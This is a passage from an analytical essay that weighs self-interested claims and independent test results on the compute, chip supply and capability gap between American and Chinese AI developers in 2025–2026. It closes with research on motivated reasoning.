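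DeepSeek's description of the final run is therefore plausible. The calculation cannot show how much DeepSeek spent on research, or how many chips it had, since a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. It also cannot show whether the chips were H800s or H100s, because both have the same peak speed.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, did not report how much computing the extra training took. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek left the figure out deliberately, because it would show that the company had more chips than it wanted people to think. Epoch AI estimated that this training cost about $1 million, but warned that it had guessed one of the main inputs.

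A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training used 512 H800s for about 198 hours and then for another 80, plus about 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. This adds up to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at $2 an hour, which is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. If these figures are right, critics were wrong to infer that DeepSeek's earlier silence concealed an expensive run. The figures are harder to check than those for V3, because the amount of computing depends on how many practice answers the model generated during training, which can't be worked out from the model's size.

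According to the same disclosure, DeepSeek had used A100s for preparatory experiments, so critics were right that the 2,048 H800s were not its whole stock. The hardware paper nevertheless presents the company as short of chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that they had deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

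In July 2026 Chinese media reported remarks that Liang had supposedly made to investors. Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*, citing the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports him as saying that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and used about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Because he was raising money for chips, Liang had a good reason to say that DeepSeek was short of them.

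But Liang probably did not expect Washington or the Chinese public to hear him, and his remarks about relying on Nvidia were awkward in a country promoting its own chips. The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder's alleged US-China AI comments go viral* reports that DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak. These circumstances make the remarks more believable if he made them, though Bloomberg could not verify the transcript.

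Liang's figure may not conflict with SemiAnalysis's. An H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so if 30,000 of the 50,000 chips were H20s, the whole stock was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. But "H-series" could mean an H20 or an H200, and a listener who does not know which chip Liang meant could misjudge its speed by a factor of more than six.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei makes the Ascend series, the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind American ones. He added that Huawei could make up for this by connecting many chips together, so there was no need to worry.

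Ren had at least two audiences. The interview appeared while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London, a month after the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips might break American export rules. Huawei therefore had good reason to seem less threatening to Washington, and Ren's admission about single chips suited that aim. Chinese customers needed assurance that they could rely on Ascend, which his claim about connecting the chips offered.

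Independent analysis supports both parts of Ren's remark. SemiAnalysis had calculated in April that Huawei's Ascend 910C was about a third as fast as Nvidia's newest chip. Huawei's largest system, which connects 384 of the chips, could perform about 300 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-chip system, but it used about four times as much electricity. Ren accurately admitted the chip's weakness but described the system favourably.

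Two days after the interview, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but warned that China was catching up quickly. A low number suited him because his department's controls were supposed to limit Huawei's output, and foreign governments would be less likely to wait for Huawei's chips if there were few to buy.

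SemiAnalysis later estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, four times Kessler's figure. The two may have counted different things. Kessler spoke of production capacity, which might exclude chips that Huawei assembled from silicon dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei had obtained a large stock of these dies through intermediaries before TSMC cut off the supply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the stock at more than two million dies. Its sources were government officials, so this estimate was not fully independent either.

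American estimates then rose sharply. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had by then concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend chips in 2026. Huawei may have been expanding that fast. But officials gave a low estimate while defending the export controls and a high one while relaxing them, so neither should count for much without the evidence behind it.

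Chinese developers have reported shortages throughout this period. In Liu's article *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies were putting massive computing power into research while Chinese companies were "relatively stretched thin". Beijing had not yet officially approved imports of the H200, so Lin's remark was useful to Alibaba in Beijing as well as in Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in the same article that Chinese chipmakers could not produce enough chips.

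### Nvidia's warnings

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the opposite case. At the end of April 2025 he told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" in AI. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced a $5.5 billion charge because of new restrictions on selling its H20 chip to China. In November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds" behind the United States. Officials who believed him had a reason to let Nvidia sell to China, because if he was right, controls would only help Huawei win customers.

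Huang knew the industry as well as anyone, and his claim about Chinese engineers may have been sincere. But a country can be close behind in designing chips and still far behind in making them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total AI chip output that year had only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. McGuire worked on export controls in the Biden White House, so he is not neutral. If his estimate is even roughly right, Huang's warning was misleading about the quantity of chips, which matters most to a company that wants to train several large models at once.

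Huang sounded different when he spoke to investors. The Standard reports that he called R1 "an excellent innovation" on an earnings call in February 2025. DeepSeek's efficiency had frightened Nvidia's shareholders a month earlier, and Nvidia was arguing that models like R1 would increase demand for its chips.

### Kimi K3 and the chips of 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), it matched or beat a leading American model in some tests with far less computing power and at a fraction of the cost. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that Chinese companies were building comparable models for a tenth of the cost and charging a tenth of the price. Moonshot, which was planning to list its shares in Hong Kong, benefited from a reputation for achieving more with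 fewer resources.

A company's public prices are a poor guide to its training costs. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged about a thirtieth of OpenAI's price for a comparable model, and Epoch AI thought this was mostly because OpenAI's markup was so large. Low training figures also spread without a company's approval. In November 2025 CNBC cited a source who said training an earlier Moonshot model cost $4.6 million. Moonshot staff replied on Reddit that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research.

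Claims that Chinese laboratories rely on inferior chips became easier to test in November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, describes a way to identify the chip from the published model. Before training starts, developers fill a model with random numbers, and the order in which a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Traces of these numbers remain after training. DePue searched for the combination of chip and starting settings that reproduced them.

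DePue tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their chips, and it gave the right answer every time. V3 matched the Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had reported, though the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell, the newer generation that American companies cannot export to China without a licence. The newest models that he could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies still matched Hopper.

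Before V4's release, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. He expected the company to remove the technical traces, according to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель на запрещенных к экспорту в Китай*. DePue's results support the official on the type of chip, but they do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia may sell Blackwells. The traces also come from the chip that created the starting numbers, and a developer could in principle have trained the model on other chips.

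DePue used the same kind of arithmetic as in the check on V3 to estimate that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months to train Kimi K3. His margin of error is wide, from 1,000 to 8,000 chips. For V3 he gets 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2,048.

A cost claim can also mislead without being false. At DePue's price of $70,000 each, 2,500 Blackwells would cost $175 million to buy. Renting them for 75 days at an assumed $4 an hour would cost $18 million. Moonshot could truthfully cite the first figure to appear well funded or the second to appear frugal.

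### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have several sources of evidence about computing power, each with large gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | Size, parameters in use, often the generation of chip | Failed experiments and unreleased models |
| Trade records and chipmakers' accounts | Legal sales, and sometimes the buyer | Smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |
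| Electricity use | The most chips that a site could run | What the chips are doing |
| Teardowns | Who made the chip and its memory | How many such chips exist |

Chinese companies can use chips abroad that don't appear in China's import records. DePue cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A count of chips inside China would not include them.

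Electricity use is a better check on claims about large sites than about small ones. An H800 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have needed about 3 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use more than that, so the site would not have stood out in satellite images. A site with 100,000 such chips would need 140 megawatts and would be much harder to hide.

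Teardowns have been good at exposing false assumptions about where chips come from. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die made by TSMC, which was not supposed to be supplying Huawei. This showed that Huawei's progress was partly due to Taiwanese manufacturing, but one chip could not show how many others contained TSMC dies.

A company's accounts might show its total spending, including on failed experiments, which none of this evidence does. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they had to publish audited figures, including their research spending, and can face penalties if these are false. DeepSeek has been preparing to list too, and The Business Times reported that it might file before the end of 2026. Audited accounts would provide the first check on its total spending, but they need not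 show how many chips it can use.

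## What American and Chinese experts say about the gap between their models

Officials care more about how good a model is than about the chips and money that went into it. In 2026, several well-placed people in both countries publicly estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Testing institutes measured the gap in the same months, so readers can compare the institutes' results with the claims of people who had a stake in the matter.

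### The summit in Beijing

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) held a summit in Beijing for leaders of China's AI industry. In Geopolitechs' translated transcript, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the moderator asks how likely it is that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin of Alibaba answers 20% and calls that optimistic. Liu translates the answer as "below 20 percent".

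Lin's main reason was the shortage of computing power. He said that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese companies, which used most of theirs on work already promised to customers. One consolation, he said, was that poor laboratories have to learn to use their chips well, while rich ones can waste them.

According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said in a gloomy keynote speech that recent open-weight releases might make people think China's models had surpassed America's. But he said the gap "might still be widening", because American developers kept most of their models closed. In eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he says more plainly that the United States has many unreleased models.

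Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought it highly likely that a Chinese company would take the lead, because Chinese companies had caught up quickly in electric cars once others had shown that the technology worked. But he said China would first have to overcome its shortages of computing power and of the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

Zhipu's shares had begun trading in Hong Kong two days before the summit, after a sale that raised $560 million. A founder in that position would normally want to sound optimistic. President Xi had also just praised Chinese AI models in his New Year address, saying they were "racing ahead". Tang's warning could have hurt Zhipu's share price, and it did not match what his president was saying.

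### Weighing a speaker's interest

To judge a statement like Tang's, a listener should ask who will hear it, what the speaker gains or loses if each of them believes it, and how the speaker could know whether it is true. Most of all, the listener should ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

An example with invented numbers shows why this last question matters. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the gap is widening or not. A founder who needs investors might have a 40% chance of admitting that the gap is widening if it is, and a 10% chance of saying so if it isn't. Hearing the admission should make the listener 80% sure that the gap is widening, because the founder is four times as likely to say so if it is true. A founder who is lobbying for chips might have an 80% chance of saying the gap is widening in either case, so the listener should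 still be only 50% sure.

If the listener thinks the two kinds of founder are equally likely to be speaking, the chance of hearing the admission is 60% when the gap is widening and 45% when it isn't, so hearing it should leave the listener only 57% sure that the gap is widening. A statement against interest loses most of its value as evidence once the listener suspects that it serves another of the speaker's interests.

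The table applies these questions to the main statements of 2026 and one from the year before.

| Speaker and claim | Main listeners | Gain if they believe it | Loss if they believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Alibaba: at most a 20% chance of a Chinese leader | Chinese officials, customers, foreign press | More chips, and patience from Beijing | Customers' confidence in Qwen |
| Tang, Zhipu: the gap may be widening | The same, and new shareholders | Support for research | Share price |
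| Yao, Tencent: a Chinese leader is highly likely | The same, and possible recruits | Recruits and prestige | Some of the urgency about chips |
| DeepSeek: its V4 model is 3 to 6 months behind | Engineers and officials everywhere | Trust in its other claims | Prestige |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic: DeepSeek's R1 is 6 to 8 months behind | Investors and politicians in Washington | Customers, and support for export controls | Some of the urgency about China |
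| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser: the US lead is 6 to 9 months | American politicians and companies | Depends on the policy he wants | The administration's claim to a comfortable lead |

Tang's remark comes closest to a statement against interest, but it harmed his interests less than it seems to. Zhipu had already sold its shares, and investors choosing between Chinese developers would not much mind a remark that applied to all of them. He also asked the government to reduce the burden of delivering products so that young researchers could work on breakthroughs, and a widening gap would help justify that request. He also could not know how good the unreleased American models were.

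But his suspicion that American developers were holding models back was reasonable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model*, Anthropic showed its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before releasing a restricted version, Fable 5, to the public.

Lin's remark about computing power described his own laboratory's daily work, but his 20% was a forecast and is weak evidence of the size of the gap. A country could stay one month behind for five years without ever leading, while one a year behind might overtake if it found a better method.

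### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

In *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, DeepSeek described its V4 model, released in April 2026, as the new state of the art among open models. But in a passage Willison quotes, it also wrote that V4 fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

A false claim of parity would have hurt DeepSeek more than Tang or Lin, because anyone could download V4 and test it. DeepSeek's estimate was also more modest than its own test scores suggested. In its results on standard reasoning tests, V4 scored higher than GPT-5.2, which was four and a half months old, and only slightly lower than GPT-5.4, which was seven weeks old. Those scores alone imply a lag of between two and four months.

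Outsiders still thought the estimate was flattering. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap "feels further". *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found the admission broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months and said the gap might be widening.

An admission can therefore point in the right direction but understate the problem, as the Soviet physicians' admissions about dirty wheelbarrows did. A company that says it is behind may be further behind than it says.

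### Four months, six or eight

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the gap for Epoch AI, the institute that had checked DeepSeek's training costs. They used its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

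Their rule for "not significantly better" was lenient. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. They also found an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same results could therefore mean a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on what counts as catching up.

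A comparison by country gives similar figures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight then, so the lag of open-weight models was a fair guide to China's. This may be changing, as Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, only through its own online service. It has no score in Epoch AI's table.

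*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared models only on their ability to attack computer systems. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best American models of February, and DeepSeek's V4 did about as well as an American model released five months before it.

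The institute also tried longer attacks on simulated company networks. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. V4 did worse than a seven-month-old American model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. The institute estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. It gave the longer attacks less weight because it had few of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it had not tuned its set-up to get the best out of them.

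A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026 two American models made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a February model, but that does not mean Chinese developers will match the April models within four months. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model yet, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a test of building attacks on Google's Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76%, Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.2 24%.

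### The American government's tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It downloaded V4, ran it on its own servers and gave it nine tests in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. CAISI chose the tests before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running V4 properly.

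To combine the tests, it borrowed a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model gets the question right is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

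A single scale hides a great deal of variation.

| Test | V4 | GPT-5.5 | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics competition (PUMaC) | 96% | 96% | Yes |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 74% | 79% | Yes |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% | No |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | No |

Both models scored close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it could not show which was better. V4 scored well below GPT-5.5 on both non-public tests. It also trailed on a public set of hacking puzzles, with an estimated score of 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%, so unfamiliar questions cannot fully explain the gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier.

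CAISI has an interest in finding that China lags. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and such a finding would help to show that the controls work or that foreign buyers should prefer American models. Outsiders can repeat the public tests because V4 is open-weight. But CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept it private, which makes the test hard to cheat on but also prevents outsiders from checking the score.

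The British results partly check the American ones. CAISI, the American centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British institute found the same on its short tasks. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old model from December 2025. But the two institutes are close allies, so a Chinese official might reasonably want a third country to repeat the work.

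### Training towards the tests

Yao told the Beijing summit that Chinese laboratories were too attached to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, though he considered DeepSeek an exception. His criticism deserves some weight because it was aimed at an industry that had just hired him. When developers know a test, they can train their model on similar questions, and the test's own questions may get into the training text by accident. The model's score then rises faster than its general ability.

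The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives about eight, the same as the American government's figure for V4, though this may be a coincidence. Private tests can make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's performance. The American centre avoided this problem by running the models itself.

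An unusual test can also expose a model that has learned only the usual ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on its test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

The Chinese developers' lower scores on unfamiliar tests do not prove that they deliberately trained for the familiar ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers and a model trained on Fable's output would see few of them. Another plausible and simpler explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into coding, which customers pay for. Kratsios was also speaking for a government that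 was considering sanctions.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests can measure a model that its developer has kept entirely in-house. Edwards and Emberson warn that American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so their figure probably understates the gap. Tang had made the same point in January.

Chinese developers may hold models back too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said it was "quite possible" that they had very good ones in private, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). He was right that Americans should not rule this out, but he offered no evidence for it, much like the Air Force officers who said that unseen Soviet missiles must be hidden. A secret Chinese model far ahead of the published ones would have needed a great deal of computing power, which Chinese developers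 consistently say they lack. It would be unsurprising if developers in either country had private models a few months ahead of their published ones, since they need time to test a model before releasing it.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to Shanghai's AI conference in July, says laboratory leaders told the visitors they felt no government pressure to close their models. But press reports at the time said Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced models. If it imposes those limits, outsiders will lose their best way to check Chinese claims.

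The estimates are nevertheless fairly close to each other.

| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | V4, five subjects | 8 months |
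| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking only | 6 months and 4 months |
| DeepSeek | V4, its own estimate | 3 to 6 months |

### Chinese replies

Chinese developers have mostly answered American measurements with their own. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it only weeks behind. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" by matching Opus 4.8 at working independently on long tasks. The American centre included Zhipu's claim in its assessment alongside its own result. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and GLM-5.2 was also well below the older Opus 4.6. The centre agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at coding when it came out.

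The assessment was fair to Zhipu in some other ways, such as using Zhipu's own instructions for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%. But the centre tested the American models with their outer safety filters switched off, which made them look stronger at hacking than the versions the public can use. That is appropriate for measuring what each country's developers can build, but not for helping a customer choose between products.

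Chinese state media have also questioned American motives. An Anthropic essay described two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead after tightening chip controls and cutting Chinese laboratories off from American models. Science and Technology Daily responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Anthropic would benefit from the policies it proposed, but an argument about motives cannot show that a test score is wrong. A Chinese institute could check the scores by running the same open-weight models on the same public tests and publishing any differences.

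### Three readings of the Chinese pessimism

Lin and Tang may have been candid. If so, their claims should match what Chinese developers say in private and what outsiders measure, and Lin and Tang should sometimes disagree with each other, as honest forecasters do.

The private evidence fits Lin's claim about computing power. In the leaked remarks of July 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that his company used about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies, which is within Lin's range. The Asia Society's visitors concluded that the shortage was real, though Chinese companies had found genuine ways around it. The speakers disagreed in public, with Yao far more optimistic than Lin.

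The evidence on Tang's claim is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months, in a study that ended in October 2025, to four in early 2026, but the two studies cover periods of very different length. The British institute found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. The American centre's estimate of the lag for the best Chinese model fell from eight months in April to six in June. Tang said only that the gap "might" be widening, and his reason concerned models that nobody outside the American companies could test.

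The second reading is that the speakers wanted help from Beijing. If so, we would expect them to ask for things that Beijing controls and to speak where officials would hear, and they did both. Tang asked for lighter burdens, and the moderator closed the panel by appealing for more computing power for young researchers. Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, and an analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the speakers were lobbying to be allowed to buy them. Liu cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and ByteDance later received conditional approval, though the report did not list Zhipu. The speeches may have had little to do with the approvals, since Semafor reported that they were already close.

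The third reading is that they wanted to seem harmless so Washington would not tighten its controls. If so, they would have avoided saying the controls worked. But Semafor reports that they cited the controls as a constraint on innovation, which is a good argument for keeping them. They were also speaking Chinese to a Chinese audience, although they must have expected foreigners to read translations.

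Zhipu's later behaviour also fits this reading badly. In June, Elon Musk predicted that China would probably have a model as good as Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Zhipu's chief executive said it would not take that long. A company trying not to alarm Washington would be unlikely to suggest an earlier date than Musk's. Zhipu was by then planning a second share listing, in Shanghai, which gave its chief executive a reason to sound confident, but GLM-5.2 had also given him better grounds for confidence than Tang had in January.

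The first two readings fit the record best, and both may be right, because someone short of chips has good reason to say so and ask for more. Lin's account of the shortage is therefore credible even if he was lobbying. The forecasts by Lin and Tang deserve less weight, since a developer who wanted Beijing's help might have made them whether or not the gap was growing.

DeepSeek more likely made its admission because it knew outsiders would test V4 than because it wanted to avoid controls. Avoiding controls is a somewhat better explanation here, because the admission appeared in an English paper that American officials were sure to read. But a company with that aim would not have published scores that put it two months behind.

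### American claims that China is close

Americans who say China is close use the claim to support opposite policies. Anthropic wrote in its essay that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence, and argued for tighter export controls to keep them from catching up. Jensen Huang, who had said China was nanoseconds behind, wanted Nvidia to be allowed to sell more chips to China.

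Anthropic and Huang could have argued for the same policies if China had been far behind. Anthropic credits the export controls with helping to give democracies a substantial lead in computing power, so it could have cited a wide gap as proof that they worked. Huang could have said that selling chips to a distant rival was safe. Their policy preferences are therefore weak evidence about the gap, and their claims that China is close should not change a listener's estimate much.

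In spring 2025 Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the excitement over DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" and said its model was six to eight months behind, mainly for lack of computing power, according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*. A year later his company was warning that China was not far behind. The statements are compatible, because a company can describe a seven-month gap as comfortable or as alarming. Both supported export controls, since they suggested first that the controls were working and later that they were not yet enough.

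A number is more useful than an adjective because others can test it. The six to nine months that Sacks gave in June 2026 is at the upper end of the measured range or slightly above it, and Clark's figure for 2025 is close to Epoch AI's average. Huang's "nanoseconds" does not match any of the measurements. Sacks's figure would suit someone who wanted to tighten the controls before the lead disappeared or someone who wanted to loosen them because they had gained so little time. Its agreement with the tests is a better reason to believe it than who said it.

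People who say "close" and "far" may also be thinking of different tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. An American company that sells coding tools has good reason to regard Kimi K3 as a close competitor. But in the joint test of attacks on Chrome, the leading American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

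## How sincere experts mislead themselves, and what adversarial collaboration has achieved

The two researchers in the imagined Shanghai meeting could give estimates of six months and two years without either of them lying. Excluding liars would not prevent this, because each researcher can unknowingly choose the models and tests that support their own estimate. Many of the Americans who overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s believed their figures, and Meselson's long campaign against biological weapons may have made him too ready to believe the Soviet physicians.

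### Wanting a conclusion and expecting it

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence, often without noticing, in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. From the outside, it can look the same as ordinary disagreement between people who started with different beliefs.

Suppose a Chinese researcher is 80% sure that the gap between the two countries is more than a year, and an American is only 20% sure. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the gap is more than a year as if it is shorter. The Chinese researcher should now be 92% sure and the American 43%. They still disagree, although both have reasoned correctly. But if the American dismisses the result as a fluke and stays at 20% because their employer has been telling Washington that China is right behind, that is motivated reasoning.

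Even someone with no stake in the answer might distrust a surprising result, because surprising results are more likely than expected ones to come from a faulty test. To tell whether the American dismissed the result out of bias, an observer would need to know what the American believed beforehand and whether they would have trusted the same test if it had come out the other way.

The economist Robert Aumann showed that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot keep disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups whose members judge a risky action differently, says that people in real disputes are unlikely to start from the same beliefs. It adds that whatever stops people from sharing data may also stop them from sharing their honest estimates. Scientists from rival states face both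 problems, so a lasting disagreement between them does not show that either is biased.

### Gun control and skin cream

In 2013 Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this bias (*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*). They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numerical skill and then a small table of results from an invented study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

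The table was designed to mislead hasty readers. In the example in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75 of the 298 cities with gun control, and rose in 107 and fell in 21 of the 128 cities without it. A reader who notices only the largest number, 223, might conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime fell in 25% of the cities with gun control and in only 16% of the others. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

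Participants with more numerical skill did much better on the skin cream question. Answers to the gun control question split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most skilled. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people used their ability selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics. If that were generally true, choosing the most expert people for a joint inquiry could make it more biased.

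Later research does not support that fear. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, reported that of ten independent teams that had tried to repeat the finding, one had succeeded (in Australia), six had failed and three had mixed results. The original researchers had argued that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on five political topics, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the sample was good enough.

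More skilled participants were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. But participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side. Prior beliefs about the topic could explain part of this gap, but about 8 points remained after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for the beliefs participants had reported. This is fairly good evidence that motivated reasoning exists but is modest in size, at least for a puzzle with a definite answer.

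### The same plan from the other side

People also rate a proposal lower when they think an adversary made it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews read a peace plan that their own government had written. Those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who knew its true source. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

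People can also distrust proposals from opponents in their own country. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish hawks, like Arabs, thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. An American who wants tighter export controls might similarly distrust a test proposed by an American who wants them lifted.

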